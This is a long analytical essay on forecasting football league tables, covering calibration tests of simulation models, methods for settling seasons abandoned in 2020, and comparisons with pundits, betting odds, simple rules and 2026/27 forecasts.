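*Does a 4–0 Win Tell Us More Than a 1–0 Win?* (2026), from the website behind *League Table Predictor*, reports the largest test of this kind. Elvidge forecast the final tables of the top four English divisions over ten seasons, at the start of each season and after about a quarter, a half and three-quarters of it. The test excludes the 2019/20 seasons of the two lower divisions, which the pandemic cut short. That leaves 38 final tables and 152 forecasts, each based on 20,000 simulated seasons.

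The test compared three versions of the forecast. The original version was fitted only to wins, draws and defeats, and used the same estimated club strengths in every simulated season. The second was also fitted to winning margins. The third was fitted to the same data as the second, but sampled new club strengths for each simulated season.

| Version | Coverage of 80 per cent points ranges at the start of the season (%) |
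|---|---|
| Results only, fixed strengths | 59.75 |
| Winning margins added, fixed strengths | 63.42 |
| Winning margins added, sampled strengths | 81.08 |

Of the 21.3 percentage points gained, 3.7 came from winning margins and 17.7 from sampling the strengths. With 872 club totals to forecast, the percentages correspond to 521, 553 and 707 successes. The improvement is too large to be due to chance.

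Under a normal approximation, coverage of 59.75 per cent means that the actual errors were about 1.5 times as large as the original forecast allowed for. In the earlier 38-match example, uncertainty about strengths raised the standard deviation from 8.1 points to 9.9, a factor of only 1.2. Ignoring this uncertainty in August therefore seems a worse mistake in practice than the example suggested, at least for this model.

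Match forecasts did not reveal the problem. Adding winning margins improved the log score of 20,096 match forecasts by only 0.22 per cent, although the score improved in all ten seasons. A change to the season simulation, which match forecasts do not test, repaired the tables.

Wider ranges always raise coverage, so the rank probability score is also needed to check the forecasts. Sampling the strengths improved the score by 0.0023 on average, with a 95 per cent range from 0.0017 to 0.0029. Elvidge calculated this range by resampling whole seasons, because forecasts made at different stages of a season share a final table and are not independent. Both changes together improved the score by about 5 per cent.

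*How to Calculate League Position Probabilities* reports that, over all four stages, the 80 per cent ranges contained 81.16 per cent of the totals and the 95 per cent ranges contained 94.18 per cent. The 95 per cent ranges were still slightly too narrow early in the season.

Elvidge also tried adding uncertainty about clubs' future form. The amount that had worked best in earlier seasons made the ranges too wide in the test seasons and did not improve the rank probability score. This supports holding each sampled strength fixed within a simulated season, though perhaps only for models whose starting uncertainty is already fairly large.

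These results come from a rating system rather than a Poisson goal model. *Tracking Football Team Strengths with a Bayesian Kalman Model* rates each club with a single number and turns the difference between two ratings directly into probabilities of a win, draw and defeat, without simulating scores. Sampling strengths should still help in a Poisson goal model, because an error in a club's estimated strength affects all of its matches, however the model generates each result.

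A more serious reservation is that Elvidge had already examined these seasons in earlier reviews of the model. The main settings came from 2000/01 to 2015/16, but a review in October 2026 led to several changes, including a new allowance for the initial uncertainty about clubs, which affects the width of the ranges. Coverage of almost exactly 80 per cent may therefore make the model look slightly better than it is. The improvement from sampling is too large to be explained mainly by these earlier reviews, and Elvidge acknowledges that future seasons will provide a cleaner test.

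### Four leagues in 2016/17

*Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* forecast the 2016/17 tables of four leagues with a Bayesian Poisson model fitted to the previous nine seasons.

| League | Champion | Forecast chance of the title (%) | Model's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesliga | Bayern Munich | 82 | Bayern Munich |
| Serie A | Juventus | 59 | Juventus |
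| La Liga | Real Madrid | 39 | Barcelona (57%) |
| Premier League | Chelsea | 14 | Manchester City (39%) |

Two of the four favourites won, close to the 2.4 wins expected from adding up the four forecast probabilities. The twelve clubs that finished in the bottom three had an average forecast chance of 41 per cent of doing so, compared with 15 per cent for a club picked at random. Pescara, last in Italy, had a 76 per cent chance, while Wolfsburg, 16th in Germany, had only 5 per cent.

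The model's largest errors were for clubs that had changed in ways past scores could not reflect. RB Leipzig came second in Germany, although the model gave them less than a 4 per cent chance of finishing in the top two. Egidi and colleagues point out that the model did not include budgets, and Leipzig's was among the largest in the league. The model also misjudged Chelsea, who had hired Antonio Conte as manager after a poor 2015/16 season.

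Egidi and colleagues also plotted 50 per cent ranges for every club's points and judged that roughly half of the actual totals fell inside. This is encouraging, but with 78 clubs the standard error is almost 6 percentage points, so true coverage of 40 or 60 per cent could easily have produced a similar result.

These may also not be genuine August forecasts. The model combines past results with bookmakers' odds on individual matches, and in August bookmakers had not yet set odds for the spring matches. If the simulation used the later odds, it included information that a forecaster would have lacked. The low figures for Chelsea and Leipzig suggest that past results influenced the forecasts more than the odds did.

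### Three Premier League seasons from half-way

*An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* stopped the 2013/14, 2014/15 and 2015/16 Premier League seasons after round 19 and simulated the rest. Its ratings, like Elvidge's, produce match results, not scores. The forecast points totals had a root mean square error of 6.5 points and an average error of 5.5. Clubs finished an average of 2.1 places from their forecast position, and the forecast top fours included 11 of the 12 clubs that finished there.

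An error of 6.5 points is close to the best possible. In the earlier illustrative calculation, luck alone produced a standard deviation of 5.75 points over 19 matches, and uncertainty about team strengths raised it to 6.4.

The rank correlation between the forecast and final tables was 0.85, but half the season's results were already known when the forecast was made. If luck accounts for a quarter of the variance in a full season's points, the half-way table should have a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the final table, so the forecast order was probably no better than the half-way order. The points forecasts may have improved on simple extrapolation. By the same rough calculation, a rule that extrapolated each club's points, with its second-half total moved towards the average, would have had an error of about 7.

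These figures don't test the forecast probabilities. The paper reports neither coverage nor a rank probability score for its tables, so readers can't tell whether clubs given a 30 per cent chance of relegation went down about 30 per cent of the time.

### The seasons abandoned in 2020

In 2020 the pandemic turned this research exercise into a practical problem, as several leagues ended their seasons early that spring and had to decide how to settle their unfinished tables. France ranked its clubs by points per match. The Dutch Eredivisie named no champion and relegated no clubs, but used the table of 8 March to award European places. Belgium declared a champion and a relegated club, then reversed the relegation.

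The underlying question dates from 1654, when the gambler Antoine Gombaud, the Chevalier de Méré, asked how two players should divide the stake if they abandoned a series of games. Suppose the series has 13 games and one player leads 5–2. The other needs to win at least five of the last six, which has a probability of 7/64 if every game is an even contest. Under Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat's solution, the leader takes the remaining 57/64 of the stake, or 89 per cent. A football league is harder to forecast because the matches are not even contests, so the forecaster has to estimate the clubs' strengths.

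An unfinished table can mislead because some clubs may have had harder fixtures than others. Half-way through a season, every club has usually met every other club once. In the second half, some clubs play their hardest matches early and others late. When Ligue 1 stopped, Lyon had played both their matches against Paris Saint-Germain, while Reims and Nice still had one to play. Lyon also had six home matches left, Reims five and Nice four.

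Two groups of statisticians proposed similar corrections. The Probabilistic Final Standing Calculator is the tool that Van Eetvelde and colleagues used to simulate the missing matches, ranking clubs by their average simulated place. Gorgi, Koopman and Lit (2021), in *Estimation of final standings in football competitions with a premature ending*, skipped the simulation and calculated each club's expected final points:

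$$\text{expected total} = \text{points so far} + \sum_{\text{matches left}} \left(3\,p_{\text{win}} + p_{\text{draw}}\right)$$

Both methods fit a bivariate Poisson model by maximum likelihood to the abandoned season's own matches. To correct for uneven fixtures, the model accounts for opponents and venues when estimating each club's strength, then forecasts the missing matches from the fixtures each club had left. The main difference is that Gorgi and colleagues give each club separate attack and defence parameters, whereas the calculator uses a single strength parameter.

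In France the two methods agreed with the official table about the top four and, apart from small changes of order, about the bottom seven. The middle of the table changed more:

| Club | Official place | By average simulated place | By expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Reims | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lyon | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Montpellier | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Monaco | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| Strasbourg | 10 | 10 | 11 |
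| Angers | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Bordeaux | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Nantes | 13 | 12 | 12 |

Both methods would have put Lyon in the European places instead of Nice. Gorgi and colleagues suggest that the remaining fixtures may explain this, but fixtures are probably the smaller part of the explanation. Their model gave Lyon an expected 18.0 points from its last ten matches and Reims 14.1. By a rough calculation, Lyon gained about 0.9 points from avoiding Paris Saint-Germain and about 0.6 from the extra home match, which leaves well over half of the difference. Most of the rest presumably reflects Lyon's goal difference, which was the second best in the league.

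In the Netherlands, Gorgi and colleagues put PSV Eindhoven third with 65.8 expected points and Feyenoord fourth with 64.9, reversing the official order. PSV had no matches left against Ajax and five left at home, while Feyenoord still had to play Ajax and had four home matches left. But with eight or nine matches left for each club, a lead of less than one expected point gives PSV only about a 56 per cent chance of finishing above Feyenoord.

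Van Eetvelde and colleagues recommend that a league declare a champion only if the leader's chance of winning exceeds some threshold, such as 80 per cent. Paris Saint-Germain would easily have exceeded it. In the Netherlands, Ajax and AZ Alkmaar were level on points, and Ajax led by only 1.3 expected points in the forecast of Gorgi and colleagues. That lead implies that Ajax had roughly a 60 per cent chance of winning the league, so the Eredivisie would still have had no champion under this rule.

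They suggest a similar rule for relegation. Toulouse had a 99.9 per cent chance of finishing in the bottom two, but Amiens only about 68 per cent, so an 80 per cent threshold would have spared Amiens relegation. However, Amiens's chance of staying up was lower than the remaining 32 per cent, because 20 percentage points of that were for finishing 18th, which normally leads to a relegation play-off.

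### How the two methods performed on complete seasons

Van Eetvelde and colleagues tested their calculator on 15 league seasons from England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, covering 2016/17 to 2018/19. They stopped each season after every match day and compared the calculator's forecasts with those of two more elaborate models. One used two years of results and gave older matches less weight, with a match from 390 days ago counting half as much as a new one. The other rated individual players.

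The calculator was worse early on because it had no information from earlier seasons. In most cases its match forecasts became nearly as accurate as the other models' after about ten match days, and by match day 25 they were as accurate in every case except the 2017/18 Serie A. The rank probability scores became similar between match days 10 and 25.

This supports using the simpler model for a season that stops in March. The evidence is only moderate, because every method's rank probability score falls towards zero as the season nears its end, whether or not its estimates of team strength are accurate. The comparison also leaves out the obvious alternative of keeping the table as it stands.

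Gorgi and colleagues did make that comparison, with far more data. They took 25 seasons in each of seven European leagues, from 1994/95 to 2018/19, and stopped each of the 175 seasons at six stages. They compared the predicted and final orders using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of clubs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The test statistics below are for all seven leagues together. Positive values favour the model, and values above 1.96 are significant at the 5 per cent level.

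| Share of season played (%) | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test statistic | 0.63 | 1.83 | 2.05 | 3.23 | 3.10 | 1.25 |

The model predicted the final table more accurately than the unfinished table did, and the difference was clear when 80 or 90 per cent of the season had gone. But a significant difference can still be small. A test statistic of 3.23 over 175 seasons means that the average gain was about a quarter of the standard deviation of the gains across seasons. If the gains are roughly normal, the model's order would be closer to the final table than the unfinished table's order in about 60 per cent of seasons.

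The model hardly improved on the table at half-way, when the remaining fixtures are nearly balanced and any improvement has to come mainly from using goals. Its advantage appeared later, when the fixtures had become uneven. This supports correcting for fixtures more than rewarding goal difference, which probably accounted for most of Lyon's rise. Goals may still help a little, as they did in Elvidge's match forecasts, but there is little evidence that they improve the order of a table.

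The top and bottom places matter most. Gorgi and colleagues also counted how many clubs each method correctly put in the top and bottom two, three, four or five. The model did better in 23 of 24 comparisons, but only three of these were significant at the 5 per cent level, and all 24 used the same seasons.

Neither method allows for uncertainty about the estimated strengths. Gorgi and colleagues found almost the same expected points and final order when they included it. This is unsurprising, because the uncertainty mostly widens the range of possible totals and hardly changes their average. It would matter more for a rule based on probabilities, such as the 80 per cent threshold.

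Van Eetvelde and colleagues decided against testing on the leagues that resumed in the summer of 2020 because those matches took place without crowds, which can reduce home advantage.

### Objections to deciding places by model

Csató (2020), in *Coronavirus and sports leagues*, agrees that an unfinished table needs correcting for the strength of opponents, but would not use a goal model. Even home advantage requires a statistical estimate, and clubs would argue about the method and the data. Football already tolerates some imbalance of this kind. In Scotland, for example, the league's format prevents every club from playing each rival twice at home and twice away, and nobody adjusts the points. Csató also doubts that administrators would accept a sophisticated model, although cricket has long used one to settle interrupted matches.

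Csató instead starts from properties of an ordinary final table and asks which of them a ranking can still have when the season is unfinished. Once the season is complete, the ranking should agree with the points table. If two clubs have the same results, the one that faced stronger opponents should rank higher. And if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, reversing all three results should not change the ranking. Most statistical models probably don't satisfy this last condition.

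A simpler formula has all three properties. Let *s* be a club's points per match minus the league average, *n* the number of matches it has played, and *m* the number it has played against each opponent. Its rating *x* is

$$x_i = \frac{s_i + \varepsilon \sum_j m_{ij}\,x_j}{1 + \varepsilon\, n_i}$$

so strong opponents raise a club's rating and weak ones lower it. The parameter ε sets how much opponents count. At zero the formula gives points per match, which is what France used. Csató applied it to six major European leagues and found that the order hardly depended on ε, so nobody would need to argue about its value. The formula uses no goals, no home advantage and no earlier seasons. It also gives no useful forecast of the final points, which Csató does not consider a serious problem because promotion, relegation and European places depend only on the order.

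The two Poisson methods used the same matches and almost the same assumptions, yet one put Monaco eighth and the other 11th. Monaco's matches had produced more goals than any other club's except Paris Saint-Germain's. A model with separate attack and defence parameters predicts fewer draws for such a club, which is worth a few tenths of a point. That was enough to change the order in that part of the table.

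Accuracy and fairness can also conflict. Using earlier seasons generally improves a forecast, especially in the autumn, but it would give a club credit for matches in a competition that had already ended. Van Eetvelde and colleagues excluded earlier seasons for this reason. Using goals raises a similar problem, because clubs played the season believing that a 1–0 win was worth as much as a 4–0 win.

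These objections are weaker when a league uses the model to divide money rather than to rank clubs. Under the compensation fund that Van Eetvelde and colleagues propose, a small error in the model changes a club's payment only slightly, whereas the same error in a ranking can determine whether a club qualifies for Europe or is relegated.

A league that wanted to use such a model would be wise to choose it before the season starts, because once play has stopped every club can work out which method favours it. In France, Lille's president, Gérard Lopez, publicly called for the rest of the season to be simulated, as Gorgi, Koopman and Lit (2020) note in the working-paper version, *Estimation of final standings in football competitions with premature ending*. Lille were fourth when the league stopped, one point behind Rennes, and both Poisson methods forecast that they would finish fourth.

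## Final-table forecasts compared with markets, pundits and simpler rules

Pundits, bookmakers and rules of thumb also produce an order for the final table, usually with far less work than a goal model needs. Most give one order and no probabilities, so comparing them with a goal model requires a measure that uses only the order.

### Mean absolute error in places

Haugen and Owren (2018), in *Predicting football tables by a maximally parsimonious model*, use the mean absolute error, which is the average number of places by which a forecast misses. If the club that finishes in place *i* was forecast to finish in place *P*(*i*), then for *n* clubs

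$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |P(i) - i|$$

A perfect forecast scores 0. The worst possible score is *n*/2, or 10 places in a 20-club league. This happens when every club forecast for the top half finishes in the bottom half. A random order scores (*n*² − 1)/(3*n*) on average, or 6.65 places for 20 clubs.

Almost anyone who follows football can beat a random order, so it also helps to know how accurate the best possible forecast would be. If luck accounts for a quarter of the variance in points, a forecaster who knew every club's true strength would still miss by about 2.4 places, by a rough calculation.

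To score a goal model this way, the forecaster has to reduce each club's row of rank probabilities to a single place. The median is the best choice because it minimises the expected absolute error. In the Ligue 1 forecast, Lyon's most likely place was fifth but their median place was sixth. The score doesn't depend on the rest of the row, so a forecast that gives Arsenal a 40 per cent chance of the title scores the same as one that gives them 90 per cent, provided both put the clubs in the same order.

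A predicted order can also be scored as a probability forecast by treating each club's predicted place as certain. Its rank probability score for the whole table is then the mean absolute error divided by *n* − 1, because each club contributes an error of 1 at every cut-off between its predicted and actual places. In a 20-club league, giving every club an equal chance of every place scores 0.175, which corresponds to a mean absolute error of 3.3. An order with a larger mean error therefore scores worse than this uninformed forecast. The order may still contain useful information, but treating it as certain is far too confident.

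### Last season's table

The simplest forecast in August repeats last season's order and puts the promoted clubs in the bottom three places, in the order they came up. In the Premier League this rule missed by 2.2 places in 2014/15, 3.5 in 2016/17, 2.5 in 2018/19, 3.3 in 2019/20 and 3.2 in 2024/25. The average is 2.9, only about half a place worse than the estimate for a forecaster who knows every club's strength. This leaves little room for a better model to stand out in a single season.

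Pielke (2015), in *The Premier League*, compared 60 forecasts of the 2014/15 table with this rule. Only seven beat it: two of the four sets of betting odds, three of the 28 statistical models, two of the 18 journalists and none of the ten fans. Two of the three models that beat the rule, Euro Club Index and Club Elo, were club rating systems.

The rule of repeating last season's table did unusually well in 2014/15, missing by 2.2 places compared with at least 2.5 in the other four seasons above. The 28 models were of many kinds, including hobby projects, and several forecasters entered more than one version. The test shows that a statistical model does not automatically beat last season's table, but it can't show how a well-fitted Poisson model would do over many seasons.

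Promoted clubs are one reason a model can be less accurate than last season's table. In August, October and December, the University of Reading published its model's most likely final place for each club in 2018/19. These forecasts were wrong by an average of 3.0, 2.4 and 1.8 places per club. The August forecast was worse than last season's table (2.5), largely because it put newly promoted Cardiff seventh and Fulham ninth. They finished 18th and 19th, and accounted for 21 of the forecast's 60 places of error. Using the most likely places instead of the medians may also have increased the error slightly.

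### Rules that use the current season

A few weeks of results can predict the final table better than last season's table does. *Premiership Predictions 2024-25*, a hobby contest scored by places missed, included the league table after three matches as an entry. It missed by 2.7 places, compared with 3.2 for last season's table. Only two contestants did better, both missing by 2.5, and the worst entry missed by 6.8. This is only one season, and a table after three matches is usually very noisy.

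Haugen and Owren studied how well the current league table predicts the final one, using eight seasons of Norway's top division, from 2009 to 2016. For each round, they measured the share of the variance in final places that the current places explained. In most seasons this share reached 80 per cent at about half-way. In 2016 it did so after only seven of the 30 rounds, although it then fell slightly for a while.

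They then repeated the calculation with goal difference instead of current place. Goal difference predicted the final table better in seven of the eight seasons, typically early on. Their explanation is that a weak team can win several even matches by one goal and lose heavily to strong opponents, so its points overstate its strength. They recommend sorting clubs by goal difference early in the season and using the current table later.

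Haugen and Owren present their goal-difference rule as an alternative to simulation, arguing that models with many parameters add uncertainty. But goal difference is also the main information a Poisson model uses, so their finding equally supports modelling goals. They acknowledge that they did not test their rule against a simulation.

Jurman (2019), in *Seasonal Linear Predictivity in National Football Championships*, tried a straight line. The method plots a club's accumulated points against the number of rounds played, fits a line and extends it to the end of the season. Jurman applied it to 9,386 club seasons from 22 divisions in 11 countries. With ten rounds left, it gave these errors:

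| Rule | Average error in final points | Average error in places, 20 clubs |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4.43 | 1.87 |
| ARIMA, a standard time-series model | 3.93 | – |
| Formula using goals for and against | 6.93 | 2.64 |
| Current table | – | 1.96 |

The straight line is only slightly better than the current table at predicting the final order. Its points forecasts don't fully count the points a club has already won, because the fitted line need not pass through the club's current total. Starting from that total and adding the club's average points per match for each remaining round avoids this.

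Jurman reports an average error of 14.24 points for the points-per-match baseline, but that can't be right. A typical club wins about 14 points in ten matches, so the figure looks like the error from assuming that clubs win no more points. By a rough calculation, forecasts from points per match should miss by just under 4 points on average with ten rounds left, about the same as the ARIMA model. Luck in those ten matches would cause an average error of about 3.3 points even if the forecaster knew every club's strength. Apart from any gain from accounting for uneven fixtures, a goal model can therefore improve on points per match by little more than half a point per club.

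Jurman's simulations support the same conclusion. With ten rounds left, the ARIMA model missed by 3.86 points for simulated clubs whose chances of winning, drawing and losing never changed, almost as much as for real clubs.

Some of Jurman's other results are harder to believe. The paper reports, for example, that with 20 rounds left the line picked the whole top six correctly in 97.6 per cent of championships. The line still misses by nearly two places with ten rounds left, so it could hardly have been that accurate earlier. The figure probably reflects a less strict test than getting all six right.

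Rules that use only the current season can be badly wrong in the autumn. In 2015/16 Juventus won 12 points from their first ten matches, which extrapolates to 46 over the season, but they finished with 91. A model with a prior from earlier seasons would have forecast a much higher total for them in October. The fairest simple rule to compare with the model would therefore combine last season's points with this season's, giving the new results more weight each week.

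The clearest evidence that a goal model improves on a simple rule is still the test by Gorgi and colleagues. Their model predicted the final table better than the current table did once 70 per cent of the matches had been played, but barely better at half-way. Neither Haugen and Owren's study nor Jurman's includes a Poisson simulation, so it is unknown when in the season one would beat goal difference or a straight-line forecast.

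### Pundits and crowds

Before the 2016/17 season, Paul Merson, a former Arsenal player who worked for Sky Sports, predicted the full Premier League table. He got Chelsea (first) and Swansea (15th) right and was one place off for eight other clubs. His largest error was for Bournemouth, who finished ninth when he had predicted 18th. Haugen and Owren calculate a mean absolute error of 2.8 places and call the prediction really impressive, because a random order would miss by 6.65 on average.

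The previous season's table is a fairer comparison than random guessing. It missed by an average of 3.5 places per team, partly because Leicester fell from first to 12th and Chelsea rose from tenth to first. Merson beat it, which suggests he knew something beyond the previous standings, but by a much smaller margin than he beat random guessing. Haugen and Owren also chose only one pundit and one season.

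Allen and Webber (2025), in *Consensus, Diversity and the Wisdom of the Crowd*, collected full predictions for 2018/19 and 2019/20 from pundits and from customers of two pubs in Bristol. They also ranked the clubs by their average odds of winning the title. The table below combines their results with Pielke's and shows the root mean square error in places, which weights large misses more heavily than the mean absolute error does. Pielke's published figures are the square root of the total squared error rather than the mean, so dividing them by √20 puts them on the same scale.

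| Forecast | 2014/15 | 2018/19 | 2019/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last season's table | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Betting odds | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Journalists and pundits | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Fans or pub customers | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Statistical models | 3.5 | – | – |

Only the odds matched or beat last season's table as a forecast in all three years. Pundits beat it once, in 2018/19, when newly promoted Wolves finished seventh, 11 places higher than that forecast placed them.

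Allen and Webber's group of 12 pundits for 2018/19 includes two computer forecasts. FiveThirtyEight's forecast had an error of 3.3, close to the group's average. Sky's had the largest error of the 12, at 4.4, because it predicted that Wolves would finish last.

The pub customers did worse on average than the pundits, even though they handed in their predictions in early September, after four or five matches, and the pundits made theirs before the season. The best of the 39 customers in 2019/20 beat every pundit and the odds, but with that many entries, someone is likely to do well by luck.

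Part of the odds' advantage comes from averaging. Allen and Webber used the average odds of more than 20 bookmakers, whereas the table scores each pundit separately. The squared error of a group's average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Averaging the pundits' predicted places gives errors of 2.6 and 4.0, compared with 2.2 and 4.1 for the odds. An average of several pundits may therefore be nearly as good as the market, though two seasons are too few to be sure.

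In 2019/20, all the groups failed to predict Sheffield United's ninth-place finish. The odds implied a 19th-place finish, and the pundits predicted last place. Forecasters who have the same information will share the same errors, and averaging their forecasts does not remove them.

Pundits and bookmakers also predict individual matches with similar accuracy. *How are Lawrenson and Merson beating the market?* (2017) reports that the two pundits picked the right result in 52 per cent of matches, while the bookmakers' favourite won in 54 per cent.

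### Turning title odds into probabilities

Outright odds give probabilities only after the bookmaker's margin is removed, and the method of removing it matters much more than it does for a single match. The break-even probabilities implied by Allen and Webber's average title odds add up to 118.65 per cent for 2018/19 and 110.80 per cent for 2019/20, compared with only 104.4 per cent for the match odds in the earlier example.

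The table shows two ways of reducing the 2018/19 total to 100 per cent. The proportional method divides every probability by 1.1865. The power method raises every probability to the same power, here about 1.13, which reduces small probabilities proportionally more than large ones.

| Club | From the odds (%) | Proportional (%) | Power (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester City | 57.7 | 48.7 | 53.7 |
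| Liverpool | 25.4 | 21.4 | 21.2 |
| Manchester United | 13.6 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Chelsea | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Tottenham | 6.6 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Arsenal | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Other 14 clubs together | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

Manchester City's chance differs by five percentage points between the two methods, so a small difference in accuracy between a model and the market could come from the conversion method rather than the forecasts.

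The right method depends on longshot bias, the tendency of bookmakers to offer odds on outsiders that are too short. There are good reasons to expect more of this bias in a title market than in a match market. A bookmaker who offers very long odds on 14 clubs risks a large payout if one of them wins, and loses little by shortening the odds on all 14. Bettors also have little incentive to correct the price. Cardiff's average figure of 0.08 per cent corresponds to odds of about 1,250 to 1, and anyone who thought these too short would have to risk about £1,250 for nine months to win £1. A match bet settles the same day, and its outcomes are rarely so improbable.

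Past titles can't show how large the bias is. If the 14 outsiders in every Premier League season had the same combined chance of winning the title as in 2018/19, the unadjusted odds would predict 1.0 outsider titles in 34 seasons, the proportional method 0.8 and the power method 0.4. Leicester's is the only such title so far, which is consistent with all three.

### What Leicester's title proves

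In August 2015, odds of 5,000 to 1 against Leicester winning the league implied a probability of 0.02 per cent, and less after removing the bookmaker's margin. Leicester's title does not prove this figure wrong, because very unlikely events sometimes happen across many clubs and seasons.

If 14 outsiders in each of the 34 seasons each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of winning the title, the probability of at least one such win would be about 9 per cent. A win would therefore be surprising but not extraordinary, and the probability would be higher if other countries' leagues were included.

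Leicester's title is nevertheless evidence that the odds were too long. The 2018/19 odds implied that the outsiders had a combined 2.9 per cent chance each season, which makes exactly one outsider title in 34 seasons about four times as likely as the earlier odds did. Bookmakers seem to have reached a similar conclusion, since even Cardiff, the longest outsiders in 2018/19, had odds only a quarter as long as Leicester's had been.

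Leicester's title is almost no evidence of how well odds or models forecast the favourites. It also doesn't show that anyone had good reason in August 2015 to rate Leicester's chances highly.

### Goal models against outright odds

No published study appears to have scored a goal model's title or relegation probabilities against outright odds over several seasons. This is the most obvious gap in the evidence, because comparing a model with match odds can't show whether it gives the right spread of final tables.

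The available comparisons are single examples. Jurman points out that the straight-line forecast correctly picked Queens Park Rangers, Reading and Wigan for relegation throughout the last 20 rounds of 2012/13, while bookmakers had thought Queens Park Rangers the least likely of eight candidates to go down. But the bookmakers set their odds before the season, and the straight-line forecast used at least 18 rounds of results. Jurman also describes the case as particularly favourable.

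Goal printed William Hill's title odds for 2024/25 beside Opta's probabilities. The odds were 6/5 for Manchester City, 13/8 for Arsenal and 13/2 for Liverpool. If the probabilities implied by the odds for all clubs added up to about 112 per cent, these correspond to chances of 41, 34 and 12 per cent after scaling the total to 100. Opta gave 82.2, 12.2 and 5.1 per cent. Liverpool won, and City finished third. The odds had given Liverpool a little over twice the chance that Opta did, but one result is weak evidence about which forecaster is better in general. Still, 82 per cent before the season looks overconfident for a league in which luck alone gives each club's total a standard deviation of about 8 points.

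### Opta and the forecasts for 2026/27

Newspapers quote Opta's simulations more often than any others. If the simulations use betting odds, they are not independent of the betting market they are compared with. Opta's owner, Stats Perform, writes that the predictions use "implicit signals" to account for the "wisdom of the crowd" behind global betting markets, which probably means that odds, or something derived from them, enter the model. Stats Perform's product page, *Opta Predictions*, lists historical data, team strengths, player performance and the location of the game, but not odds. Neither page gives the model's equations or the weight of each input. Sky openly includes odds in its forecast.

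Opta's predicted order can also stay close to the simplest rule, which is to repeat the previous season's table. According to Sky Sports, its predicted top six for 2025/26 was the same as the previous season's. It put Manchester United 12th, but they finished in the top four.

Opta gave Arsenal a 38.0 per cent chance of winning the 2026/27 title, as Babalola (2026) reports in *EPL 2026/27*. In the Economics Observatory's *Scorecasting the Premier League* (2026), published at the start of that season, James Reade used a model with Elo ratings and made Manchester City clear favourites. Statfinch's *Premier League 2026/27 forecast* (2026) started from the position on 29 November and simulated the rest of the season 20,000 times using expected goals, a measure of the quality of scoring chances.

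| Outcome | Opta, August | Reade, August | Sky, August | Statfinch, 29 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenal champions | 38.0 | 22 | 50.6 | 80 |
| Manchester City champions | 20.5 | 60 | 27.5 | 10 |
| Liverpool champions | 9.2 | 15 | – | 4 |
| Chelsea champions | 4.1 | 0.1 | – | under 1 |
| Hull relegated | – | 87 | 81.6 | 30 |
| Ipswich relegated | – | 81 | 47.5 | 80 |
| Coventry relegated | – | 48 | 43.1 | 71 |
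| Nottingham Forest relegated | – | 5 | 43.1 | 5 |

The August forecasts disagree far more than simulation error could explain. Reade's estimate of City's chance of winning the title is three times Opta's, and Sky's estimate of Nottingham Forest's chance of relegation is more than eight times Reade's. Reade gives all clubs other than City, Arsenal and Liverpool a combined title chance of only about 3 per cent, while Opta gives them 32 per cent. Reade describes the method as projecting historical patterns into the future, so it may largely miss the summer's changes, such as the departure of City's manager, Pep Guardiola.

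These differences are large enough that even one season's title gives some evidence about which forecast is better. An Arsenal title would favour Opta over Reade by a factor of 1.7, a City title would favour Reade over Opta by a factor of 2.9, and a title for any club outside the three favourites would favour Opta by a factor of about 11.

Opta's title forecasts have also become more spread out. In August 2024 Opta gave the top three clubs a combined 99.5 per cent chance of winning the title, and in August 2026 only 67.7 per cent. The league may have become more even, but a difference this large suggests that the model also changed. If so, Opta's results from earlier seasons are weak evidence of how accurate its current forecasts are.

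In *Premier League Predictions*, published on the opening day, the football writer Jonathan Wilson (2026) predicted the full table without probabilities, putting Arsenal first, Chelsea second, Manchester United seventh and Hull last. By early December, his order and Sky's simulation were both wrong about United and Hull. Sky's simulation had given these outcomes some probability, whereas Wilson's order can't show how surprising they would be.

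Gokal (2026) reports in *Opta Supercomputer predicts shock Tottenham finish under De Zerbi* that on 23 November Opta expected Tottenham to finish 11th with 51.29 points and gave them a 6.95 per cent chance of reaching the Champions League. Six days later, Statfinch expected them to finish with 49 points and put that chance at less than 1 per cent.

The gap of two points explains only a small part of this. If qualifying takes 67 points and 27 matches are left, luck alone gives a standard deviation of about 6.9 points. A club expected to finish with 49 points would then qualify about 0.5 per cent of the time, and one expected to finish with 51.3 about 1.3 per cent. The standard deviation would have to be about 10 points to give a probability of 6 or 7 per cent. Opta may therefore allow for much more uncertainty about Tottenham's strength, as a forecast in November should, though probably not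 enough to raise the standard deviation to 10. It may also count fifth place, which qualified in the previous two seasons, whereas Statfinch's probabilities add up to about four places.

Statfinch's forecast also moved sharply from week to week. Ipswich's chance of relegation rose from 57 to 80 per cent in a single round. By a rough calculation, that is equivalent to lowering their expected total by four or five points relative to their rivals. Such a large change after one match suggests that the simulated range of final totals is too narrow or that the model gives the latest results too much weight.
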